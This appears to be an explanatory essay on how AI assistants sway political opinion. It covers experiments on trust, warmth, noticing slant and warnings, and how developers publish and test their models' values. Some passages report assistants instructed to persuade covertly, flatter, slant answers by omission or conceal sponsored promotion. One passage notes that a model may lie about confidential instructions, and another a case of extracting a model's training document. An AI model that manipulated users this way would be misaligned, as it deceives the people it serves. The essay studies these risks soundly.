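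The averages could hide differences between people. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points. Among participants in the Covid experiment who knew they were talking to an AI, those who believed more strongly that machines are objective changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.33). But the researchers asked about this belief only after the debate, so being persuaded may have improved people's opinion of machines.

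In the first conversation of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers won over 83 per cent of people who disagreed with them, and human advisers won over 50 per cent. This difference may not show that people trust machines to be impartial. Although the researchers called both "an advisor", 94 per cent of people with an AI adviser recognised that it was an AI. But the AI's messages were about four times as long, which could explain its lead. People who mistook a human adviser for an AI were also about as likely to follow the advice as those who knew the adviser was human.

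### Warmth and rapport

An assistant's influence might come from rapport. Many assistants joke, sympathise and praise the user's question, and people may give them some of the trust they would give a friend. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes the research on warmth as mixed. It mentions a study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

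In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people in the UK read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and decided whether to approve a risk budget that experts had recommended. They then questioned an assistant that gave everyone the same arguments against the experts' assessment. Some got a plain version, and others got one that praised their questions and added emojis. The researchers also varied whether the assistant explained its points in terms of the participant's job or hobbies.

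The plain assistant was the most persuasive. With only warmth or only personal references added, it reduced confidence in the experts by about 7 fewer points out of 100. With both added, it was about as effective as the plain version. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, or that personal references may have diluted its arguments. However, the added warmth was superficial, and people already found the plain version fairly warm.

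Neither change made a detectable difference to what people decided. In every version, 54 to 60 per cent of those who had first approved the budget then rejected it. Every participant talked to an assistant, so some might have changed their minds without one, but only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it. People who considered themselves familiar with AI tended to rate the assistant's competence lower but follow it more often, another sign that stated trust and reliance can differ.

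A chatbot doesn't seem to need to be liked more than other chatbots to influence people. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a small group of participants rated a chatbot designed to shift moral judgements and a control chatbot about equally likeable and convincing.

A human-like identity can also change people's feelings without changing their opinions. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans discuss an issue with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Among people whose chatbot agreed with them, those whose chatbot posed as a member of the other party felt about 4 points warmer towards that party than those whose chatbot posed as a member of their own. Participants' positions on the issue barely moved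 in any group, and most of the other effects had disappeared a month later.

The best evidence that manner matters concerns flattery. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, though they did not assign advisers to flatter. In the experiment on ranked-choice voting, which did assign a flattering tone, the tone had less effect than slanted information.

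### Information against manner

An assistant's influence seems to depend more on what it says than on its identity or tone. Boissin and colleagues also varied whether GPT-4o wrote in a human-like or a neutral style, and this made no clear difference. They conclude that the persuasion comes from facts and evidence. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, cites work by Costello and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion.

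Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead over human experts to the amount of information in its replies, but shortening and slowing those replies may also have made the AI seem more like a person typing. They did not ask whether participants thought their partner was human, because the question could have affected later conversations. The label experiments make the researchers' explanation more plausible, since people gave no extra weight to arguments just because they believed an AI had written them.

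A personal story can be as persuasive as a densely factual answer. In the study by Chen and colleagues, some participants didn't talk to Claude but watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described, from direct experience, excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The video raised support by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and the chatbot by 0.36, and a little over half of each effect remained after five weeks.

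An assistant's human-like manner may have more effect on whether people come back to it than on how much a single answer changes their opinions. Most of these experiments involved only one message or conversation, so they could not show an effect on whether people come back.

### A month of daily conversations

The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran a much longer trial, in which 2,028 UK adults talked with an assistant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers adjusted the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, to create five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own. Some participants discussed personal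 and emotional topics, and others discussed UK policy.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. They never rated the warm versions as more helpful. But people with a warm version felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and saw the assistant as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, while the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that moderate level.

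An assistant's warmth increased reliance by only 2.7 points, measured by people's own reports of acting on its advice, using its information or wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. The topic mattered more. People who discussed personal matters reported 8.6 points more reliance than people who discussed policy. Someone who consults an assistant about a divorce may therefore come to depend on it more than someone who consults it about housing policy, whatever its tone.

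The trial did find that warmth changed opinion on one contested question, whether AI is conscious. After a month with a warm version, people's belief that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings was 4.9 points higher than after a month with a cold one. In a separate group who had talked to the assistant only once, Kirk and colleagues found no clear difference a month later. But an assistant that claims to have feelings gives people a reason, though a poor one, to think it has them, whereas the same manner gives them no reason to favour or oppose a policy such as rent control.

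### Companions and political opinion

A third of the trial's participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4 per cent did so daily. It is unclear whether such a relationship makes people more open to an assistant's politics. The trial's results cover attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, but not whether the conversations about policy changed participants' views on policy. To test the effect of the relationship, researchers would need to give warm and cold versions of an assistant the same political slant, have people talk to them over several months, and measure opinions well after the conversations ended.

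Such a trial might still underestimate the effect on people who seek out a companion, because they are probably lonelier or more willing to confide in a machine than people whom researchers assign to one. Attachment could make these users less likely to question an answer, or to stop using the companion if they notice a political slant. It could also have little effect on their politics, since people often stay close to friends who vote differently.

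The timing of a slant may matter too. A user might grow attached to an assistant that rarely discusses politics before its developer changes how it answers questions about rents. Jones and colleagues showed that a good record can make a false answer more persuasive after only four short conversations. Nobody seems to have tested this effect after a year of friendly conversations.

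## Whether users notice a political slant

Trust in an assistant would matter less if users could tell when an answer was slanted. Suppose the tenant asks about rent control and gets an answer that describes the harm to housing supply at length but never mentions the people who keep their homes. She might recognise the slant if she saw a second answer that stressed those people. Without a second answer, she would have to notice the slant unprompted or already know that this assistant tends to favour landlords. Even if she knew, the answer might still lower her opinion of rent control. People seem to be much better at comparing answers than at noticing a slant unprompted, knowing an assistant's reputation or resisting a slant they know about.

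### Comparing answers on request

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 language models from eight companies 30 political questions and had Americans judge the answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, comparing answers head to head without knowing which models had written them. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

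Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and Google's the least, with a fourfold difference between them. Elon Musk's xAI came second, although it promotes its models' output as unbiased.

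One of the answers, from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, said that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives nobody a second chance. It left out victims' families and deterrence, and people rated it as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested newer models and mainly asked people whether they approved of an answer. Their 7,434 American participants each stated their position on four of 20 disputed policies and read one answer about each, without knowing which model wrote it. The questions came from real Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry.

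The researchers define an answer's neutrality by its average approval, from 0 to 1, among people on each side of an issue. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The most neutral answer is the one on that frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. The table gives average approval over the 20 issues.

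| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
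| GPT-5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Grok's default answers and GPT's two-sided answers both have a gap of only 0.01, but both liberals and conservatives liked the two-sided answers better. Grok's gap is also small only on average. Liberals liked its answers much more than conservatives did on some issues, such as abortion, and much less on others, such as deportation. The two-sided answer came closest to the researchers' definition of neutrality on 60 per cent of the issues.

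Both studies found a slant by averaging the judgements of thousands of people. GPT's default answers had a gap of 0.12, about half a step on the five-point scale that participants used. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, a plausible assumption for such a scale, a survey would need about 100 readers on each side to detect that gap reliably. Someone reading a single answer has little chance of distinguishing it from an ordinary difference in wording.

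### Why perceived slant is not proof of slant

People may see a slant in an answer that is correct. A supporter of rent control may think the assistant is against her if it says that rent control tends to raise rents in uncontrolled dwellings, although most of the studies in Kholodilin's review found that it does. Hall told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct, and that even an assistant that claimed only to state facts might seem biased. Stray's group tried to avoid this problem by choosing disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than disputes about facts, such as whether the climate is changing.

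Partisans can also object to a balanced text because it presents the other side's case. Researchers on news call a version of this the hostile media effect, in which people on both sides think the same report favours their opponents. One participant who read a two-sided answer about school vouchers complained that the issue did not have two sides and that supporters of vouchers were wrong. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the two-sided answer than for one that argued their own side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14 per cent lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people disliking any presentation of the opposing case, since the answers always gave each side one paragraph.

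Averaged over all the issues, though, the loss of approval was below 10 per cent. Readers rated the fairness of the two-sided answer at most 2 per cent lower than that of the answer that argued their own side. Most people therefore accepted balance, but they found a one-sided answer at least as fair when it agreed with them. A supporter of rent control may be slower to notice a slant towards tenants than one towards landlords.

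People's ratings of an AI system's bias may partly reflect what they think of AI in general. In an experiment with an automated fact-checker, *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* found that people who trusted AI rated the system's bias differently from others. Participants' earlier opinions on the issue made no significant difference to their ratings.

The results of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall are still hard to dismiss. Democrats and Republicans agreed about which way the models leaned, but they should have disagreed if they had only been reacting against their opponents' arguments. Head-to-head comparison also fits the comparative definition of slant that Gentzkow and colleagues use. But that definition depends on how a source shifts its readers' opinions. Ratings of slant or approval don't measure this, since an answer that both sides like could still shift their opinions.

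### Noticing a slant in one's own conversation

People using an AI assistant don't normally get two answers to compare for political slant. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a University of Washington experiment that comes closer to ordinary use. Some participants unknowingly used a liberal or conservative version of GPT-3.5, while others used a neutral one. After participants had discussed both an obscure policy and a city budget with the model, the researchers asked them whether it had been biased.

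In each party, 54 per cent of those who had used a biased version said it was probably or definitely biased. That is not a high share for a model instructed to answer as a radical partisan. Some of these users may have been guessing, or the question itself may have made them suspicious. The researchers did not compare this figure with the share of users of the neutral version who also suspected bias.

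Participants who recognised the bias shifted their opinions towards it about as much as those who did not, though Fisher and colleagues caution that the groups were too small to rule out a difference. Participants were also not randomly assigned to recognise the bias. They may have suspected it because they noticed their opinions moving, which would hide any protection that suspicion gave them. The experiment is now useful mainly as an early warning, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and the bias was cruder than one a developer would be likely to build in.

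Its analysis of the budget conversations helps explain why nearly half the users missed the bias. The liberal, conservative and neutral versions used much the same persuasion techniques, including appeals to values and to authority, but they framed the subject differently. The conservative version wrote more about safety and veterans, and the liberal one about education and a fairer society. Each point was reasonable to raise when dividing a city budget, so users may not have found any single sentence suspicious.

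People recognise a political position more easily when the assistant argues it openly. Kim and colleagues had chatbots pose as Democrats or Republicans, then asked people whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. Most answered correctly, but people were worse at recognising disagreement than agreement, particularly when the chatbot claimed to belong to their own party. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's respectful tone softened the disagreement.

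Users can be much less likely to notice bias when the assistant hides its aim. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people used an assistant that promoted sponsored products in some conditions. Only 14.6 per cent reported any bias or promotion when the assistant concealed its intent to persuade, compared with 39.9 per cent when labels marked it. A political slant may be easier to notice than an advertisement because people know their own politics, or harder because there is no product name to notice.

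### What an assistant's reputation is worth

DiGiuseppe and Robison surveyed Americans in the winter of 2025–26 for *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Most people in the group that received no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, although Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against them. That may change, as Donald Trump has often called AI "woke", Elon Musk blames left-wing training data, and activists on the left have started a "QuitGPT" campaign over AI companies' political donations.

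People may assume that an assistant without such a reputation is impartial. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research in which people thought chatbots were less biased and less intent on persuading than human sources, and so were less resistant to hearing opposing views from them. This impression may have little effect, because the experiments that changed only whether the source was labelled AI or human did not find that people followed an AI more readily.

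An assistant's political reputation can also be wrong. Musk promoted Grok as an alternative to progressive assistants, but in 2025 American raters judged xAI's models to have the strongest left-wing slant after OpenAI's. A year later, Stray's group found Grok's answers almost evenly balanced in approval. A Republican who chose Grok for its politics would have been misled in 2025 and, a year later, would have learned little about how it would answer on any particular issue.

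### Suggestions that become the writer's own words

People may find a slant hardest to notice when an assistant helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them the one-sided assistant described earlier. The assistant shifted their opinions as well as their texts, but most participants did not notice that it was biased, according to AIhub's *writing with ai help can shift your opinions* (2023).

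Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech led a larger experiment, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports that about 2,500 people wrote about political issues with suggestions from a biased assistant. The researchers gave the assistant left-wing positions on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right-wing ones on fracking and votes for people with felony convictions. Participants moved towards the assistant's position whether it was left-wing or right-wing, so the result does not depend on one side having better arguments.

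Scientific American reports that participants tended not to think the suggestions were biased or to notice that their own views had changed. Naaman said that warning people to be careful, either before or after they wrote, did not help.

The suggestions also changed attitudes more than similar arguments in static text did. The researchers' explanation, reported in Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, is that users in effect write the biased view themselves, and writing in favour of a position can change what a person believes. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI suggestions, found that writers first looked at what the AI offered and then adapted it to their own tone and experience, so that the AI's framing became part of their own reasoning. The study's researchers note that their evidence is not strictly causal.

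If an assistant suggests the phrase "price controls that discourage building" for the tenant's letter to the housing department, she may change "discourage" to "slow down" and feel she has improved the point. She then regards the sentence as her own, so a general warning about biased AI gives her little reason to doubt it.

### Warnings before a conversation

Two other experiments from 2026 found that warnings do help. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested warnings on 2,144 Americans, each of whom held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject. One such belief was that laws limiting rent increases improve the amount and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried to talk each person out of one belief, under instructions to be truthful but as persuasive as possible.

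Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw only a waiting screen, and another quarter saw a notice that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts. The rest read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. For half of this last group, the warning also described the political donations or statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and showed him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, depending on which party the reader opposed.

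Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who got no warning. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, which had a photograph. The warnings reduced persuasion by 23 and 28 per cent respectively. Among people who had held their belief strongly, 34 per cent of those who got no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22 per cent of those who got the stronger warning.

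People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, according to a language model's comparison of the transcripts. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the warning gave them a partisan motive to look for counterarguments. About three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, report a larger reduction. Their warning was that language models can sound confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 people then discussed denser housing and zoning rules with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The model usually argued against the person's starting position.

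The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by an average of 48 per cent. The change was fairly small to begin with, so the reduction came to only about 2 points on a 0–100 scale. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference beyond the general warning. The warnings did not detectably lower people's trust in AI, so they seem to have made people careful about the conversation without putting them off AI altogether. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

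### Why the warnings had different effects

The table compares the three experiments.

| Study | What people did | What the warning said | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues | Wrote about a policy with biased suggestions | The AI would be, or had been, biased | No reduction found |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Discussed an economic belief with ChatGPT | Its training data favoured the other party | 23–28% less persuasion |
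| Orchinik and Rand | Discussed housing or another political topic | Models can be prompted to persuade and may give one side | About 48% less persuasion |

The conflict probably arises mainly because the tasks differ. In a conversation, users can see that the argument is the assistant's and not their own, and suspicious users can argue back, as DiGiuseppe and Robison saw people do. Someone who accepts a suggestion while writing has nobody to argue with and may be concentrating on finishing the paragraph.

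*Warning people about the risk of AI error* offers some support from a non-political task, in which people classified cases with an AI's help. In one of its three experiments, a general warning did not stop people from following the AI's wrong suggestions while they worked with it, but it did make them less likely to repeat its mistakes later, when they worked alone. A warning may therefore have some delayed benefit that the writing experiment did not find.

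The wording of a warning may also matter. Orchinik and Rand told people what to look for by describing a motive to persuade and a method, which was leaving out one side. Scientific American describes the warning in the writing experiment as being about misinformation, while Naaman speaks of bias. If it was about false statements, it would not have helped much against suggestions that were opinionated but accurate. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who saw the general notice about bias were easier to persuade than those who saw the partisan warnings, perhaps because no one had a reason to take the general notice personally.

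Timing explains less of the difference between the conversation and essay tasks, because warnings failed even when people saw them before writing. Both conversation experiments gave the warning just beforehand, while a warning given after someone has written an essay comes too late to change how she wrote it. Testing the same warning on both tasks would show how much of the difference is due to wording.

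Some of the benefit in the conversation experiments may also come from how people answer surveys. Someone who has just read that a machine will try to manipulate her might report a smaller change of mind to avoid seeming gullible.

A warning can also lead people to reject accurate information. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT defended the view of most economists, so people who resisted it kept beliefs that most experts consider wrong. A politician who called an accurate assistant biased could have the same effect. Outside experiments, users see much weaker warnings. Harrison describes the notice at the bottom of some chatbots' screens that the AI can make mistakes. It does not warn a tenant that an answer may leave out half the subject even if every statement in it is correct.

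### Cues from outlets, source lists and teachers

Readers can anticipate a newspaper's political slant from its name. Someone who reads about rent control in a paper known for its free-market opinions knows what to expect, and search results show whether a page comes from a landlords' association. An assistant's answers all carry the same developer's name, whether they are about recipes or abortion, so users can infer much less from it about the politics of a particular answer.

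Naming news outlets in an assistant's answers may not change much. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 705 Americans chatbots that checked political headlines. One drew on left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and Mother Jones, and the other on right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. In the first of two experiments, a tutorial listed example outlets, and every citation in the chat had a blue or red badge showing its political side. The researchers had also told each chatbot to reflect its side's principles.

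Both chatbots lowered people's trust in false headlines and raised it in true ones, even when the chatbot's politics opposed the user's. A mismatch reduced the effect only for true headlines from the other political side. Most of the corrections were presumably right, so people were sensible to accept them. But He and colleagues found that people also changed their trust when the chatbot was wrong or could not reach a verdict. The badges showed the sources' politics but did little to help people judge whether a particular answer was accurate.

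Knowing an older source's politics does not fully protect people from its influence. Fox News's effect on voting, for example, did not shrink as viewers got to know the channel. But an outlet's name helps people choose what to read and which other sources to check it against, and rival editors can publish what the outlet left out.

Students may notice a teacher's slant more easily than an editor's or an assistant's, because they hear her on dozens of subjects over a year. They learn that she dislikes landlords, or that she always gives the government's side first, and a classmate may point it out. But they learn very little from her about what the curriculum leaves out, since she may not know that herself, and students who have used only one textbook have nothing to compare it with.

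A user who talks to an assistant for a year might learn to recognize its political slant. But few conversations are about politics, their subjects vary, and the assistant may adapt its slant to the user, so a stable pattern is harder to see.

### The slant that users miss

Users have a fair chance of noticing when an assistant openly argues for a side they oppose, especially on a subject they know. They may also notice loaded words and claims that contradict their own experience. For example, a landlord who has stopped repainting his flats because of rent control will probably object if he reads that rent control never affects maintenance.

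Users are less likely to object to a slanted answer when they agree with it, or when its points are accurate but all support one side. A neutral tone makes such a slant harder to notice and may not make it less effective. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested this on conspiracy theories. An AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without instructions to persuade reduced belief by 11.6 points, which was not detectably different from the effect of an AI that was trying to persuade. An AI that tried to persuade without evidence reduced it by only 3.8 points. The experiment used facts against unfounded beliefs, and a partial selection of facts might be less effective in a policy dispute.

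Omission is the hardest slant to catch because the reader has to know what is missing. People who rated the Alibaba model's answer could recall arguments about deterrence and victims' families because they had heard them for years. A voter asking about an unfamiliar local rent measure doesn't already know the arguments. If the answer covers only the fall in construction, she can confirm that every figure is correct and still not learn that sitting tenants usually pay less.

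She can ask for the strongest arguments on the other side, which would probably bring up the tenants. But she has to suspect that a side is missing before she thinks to ask, and the same model would then choose which of that side's arguments to give her.

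## What outsiders can learn about the values built in

A tenant who can't tell what an answer leaves out might look up the rules the developer gave the assistant. Researchers could also test the assistant on users' behalf. Older sources disclose some of their choices too, so the comparison depends on which choices each source makes public.

### What editors, schools and search engines disclose

A newspaper usually puts the reporter's name on a story, and many papers print corrections. Its editorials may state its position on rent control. American papers were once even more open about their politics. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by Andrew Hall, cites research that found almost 90 per cent of the urban dailies that covered politics in 1870 advertised their connection to a party. But papers rarely explain why a reporter interviewed one landlord and not another, or disclose what an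 editor cut.

Parents can usually read the official curriculum and the textbook. They have no record of what a teacher said when a student asked whether landlords were greedy, although 25 students heard the answer. Google publishes the guidelines for its human raters and a general account of its ranking factors, but not how much each factor counts. A tenants' union can see that its page has fallen from third place to ninth, but cannot find out exactly why.

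### The published rules for assistants

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which anyone may read and reuse, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering, and regards refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as a form of agenda. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally give the relevant context "without taking a stance", but it should still state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. On factual questions, it should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.

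These rules leave room for judgement on rent control. "Does rent control work?" combines the factual question of whether a cap reduces building with the question of whether a city should have one, which is partly about values. OpenAI wants each side of a topic to get attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". If voters like a cap and economists don't, those two criteria conflict, and the rule does not rank them.

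A business building on OpenAI's models can also override the objective default. In one of the Spec's examples, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved answer begins with "No". OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, though it says some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies. A landlords' association could presumably use the same method to set up a chatbot that opposes rent control.

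Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly lists "providing balanced perspectives on controversial topics" among the defaults that a business can turn off, for example to help people practise for debates. The published rules are therefore a better guide to ChatGPT and Claude themselves than to other companies' products that use the same models.

OpenAI makes a stronger promise about its own products. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company never to use system prompts to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. But users may not be able to see those prompts, so they have to take much of this on trust.

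Asking the assistant about its instructions is not a reliable check either. OpenAI wants its models to refuse to reveal confidential instructions rather than lie about them, but it prefers a lie to revealing them. It permits lying only as a last resort, when the information is explicitly marked as confidential or someone is clearly acting in bad faith, and expects such cases to be extremely rare. Anthropic lets Claude keep a system prompt secret but tells it not to deny that one exists.

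Publication is useful despite these gaps. If ChatGPT told the tenant, without being asked, to vote against a rent cap, she could point to the rule it had broken. OpenAI argues that publishing the model's intended behavior helps people distinguish a bug from a feature. Telling them apart is much harder when an answer spends four sentences on housing supply and one on sitting tenants, because a reader could defend either that balance or a more equal one under the Spec.

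The public has also learned about some rules before a developer chose to publish them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training, and Anthropic published the full constitution in January 2026. The full text is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the system prompt Anthropic had published for Opus 4.5, so someone who had read only the system prompt would have missed most of the written guidance.

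### Layers that stay hidden

OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". It describes the behaviour the company wants from its models, but not the full training process or every internal policy distinction. It also leaves out parts of the product around the model, such as memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. Anthropic likewise says it may give Claude supplementary guidelines on particular issues, such as medical advice and cybersecurity.

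| Layer | What outsiders may be able to read | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | General descriptions and announcements of deals with publishers | The full collection and the terms of those deals |
| Rules for good answers | The Model Spec or constitution | More detailed internal policies |
| Human rankings of answers | An outline of the method | The raters' instructions and their decisions |
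| Reward model, which scores answers during training | Research papers on the technique | The scores it gives to particular political answers |
| System prompt | The full text for some products | Instructions from many businesses that use the model |
| Classifiers and filters | General usage policies | The exact conditions that trigger them |
| Reasoning before an answer | Sometimes a summary | The full text, for some OpenAI models |
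| Updates | New versions of the rules and release announcements | Many of the resulting changes in political answers |

Developers keep information secret for several reasons. OpenAI says it hides some models' reasoning partly because the text may contain material that breaks its rules and partly to protect itself from competitors. Contracts can also require secrecy. Dragomir describes a market in which large publishers license their work to AI companies on private terms, while local and non-English journalism mostly gets no such deals. An assistant might therefore draw more on a national paper's coverage of rents than on a local paper's, for commercial reasons that readers can't see.

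Someone who knew all the rules still would not know how a model behaves. OpenAI aims to write the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, so current models may not yet follow all of it. Training can also teach a model something the company did not intend, fail to cover unusual situations, or produce the right answers in tests for reasons that don't hold in other situations. If an assistant gives a slanted answer on rent control, its developer may have wanted the slant, overlooked it or tried unsuccessfully to remove it.

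### Why the cause is hard to identify

Different layers can produce the same answer. Timoneda cites research by Urman and Makhortykh, who found that Google's consumer chatbot refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 per cent in English. Google might have used a stricter filter for Russian, or its raters might have rewarded caution more often in that language. The Russian text in the training data could also have contributed.

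Researchers can sometimes narrow down the cause of refusals by putting the same questions to the underlying model through its API, the programming access that developers sell to businesses. If the refusals disappear, the likely cause is the consumer product's filters or system prompt. If they remain, the cause may be the model itself or a filter that the developer placed on the API.

The same problem arises when an assistant starts an answer on rent control with the harm to housing supply. Economists' papers may have been prominent in its training text, raters may have preferred a clear verdict, or a web search may have returned a landlords' website first. Each cause would need a different remedy. If the lean came from the training data, a new system prompt might hide it without removing it, and it could reappear in another company's product.

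Some developers release their models' weights, which allows researchers to run a model without the product's filters and system prompt. That removes the filters and prompt as possible causes of an answer, but nobody can read the weights to find the sentence that made the model put supply first.

### How developers test for political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's test has about 500 prompts, each written in five versions with a different political slant, and distinguishes five kinds of bias. The versions of a prompt about rent control might range from an angry tenant's question through a neutral one to an angry landlord's. The company can then see whether slanted questions lead to biased answers.

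OpenAI's stated goal was for ChatGPT to have no political bias in any direction. But a news report, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, points out that OpenAI did not define bias itself. Instead, it measured particular behaviours, including whether ChatGPT talked as if it had political opinions, amplified a user's emotional language or covered only one side of a disputed topic. These behaviours matter, but a calm answer with no personal opinion can still be based on selectively chosen facts.

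Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions, such as an essay for a rent cap and an essay against one. If Claude writes a full, well-argued essay for one side and a short, hesitant one for the other, it is not being even-handed. This is a good way to detect unequal help, but it is less informative about default answers, because a model could write two equally good essays on request and still put the same side first whenever it answers a neutral question.

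Both tests use a single exchange and vary the prompt but not the user, so they cannot detect the mirroring that Timoneda found over several messages or the effect of memory seen in the Princeton audit.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall calls the two companies' work serious and methodologically thoughtful, but objects that each used its own models as judges, which may share the bias they are supposed to detect. His group also found that models' ratings of slant often differed from those of American readers. He adds that the public is unlikely to trust a company that grades its own product, even if the grades are right. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta and a16z crypto on unrelated matters.

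The companies presented their results as evidence that their models were not ideologically biased, but Hall's human raters had judged nearly all major models to be left-leaning. The studies used different questions and may have covered different versions of the models, so both results could be accurate. An assistant might also treat opposing requests equally and still sound left-leaning to most readers.

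Self-grading is easier to check when a developer publishes its method. Anthropic released the code for its test, so outsiders can run it with another company's model as the judge, or ask people to rate the same answers. Anthropic also published results on even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals in the system card, or technical report, released with Claude Opus 4.5. Hall wants such reports to add ratings by users and independent organisations.

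OpenAI released a broader set of tests, called Model Spec Evals, in March 2026. It uses a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible. The company reports that newer models comply better, but acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by more recent rules. The scores measure compliance with OpenAI's rules, not whether a different rule on contested topics would be fairer.

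### Asking the same question ten thousand times

Assistants have a real advantage over editors and teachers in one respect, because researchers can experiment on them cheaply. Suppose a research group asks an assistant whether rent control works and counts how often the answer mentions sitting tenants. If p is the share of answers that mention them and n is the number of answers, the 95 per cent margin of error is about:

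1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 60 per cent of an assistant's answers to a question take one position, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 answers and 1 point with 10,000. Outsiders can then change "I am a tenant" to "I am a landlord" in the question, keep everything else the same and ask another 10,000 times. No editor would rewrite the same story thousands of times for an experiment. A teacher who tried to repeat a lesson would remember the previous one, get tired and probably behave differently with an observer in the room.

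Such testing can reveal policies that a developer has never announced, as it did with the questions about Putin, and provide evidence about whether a published rule works in practice. An outsider may therefore be able to learn more about how an assistant responds to a particular question than about how a newspaper editor would.

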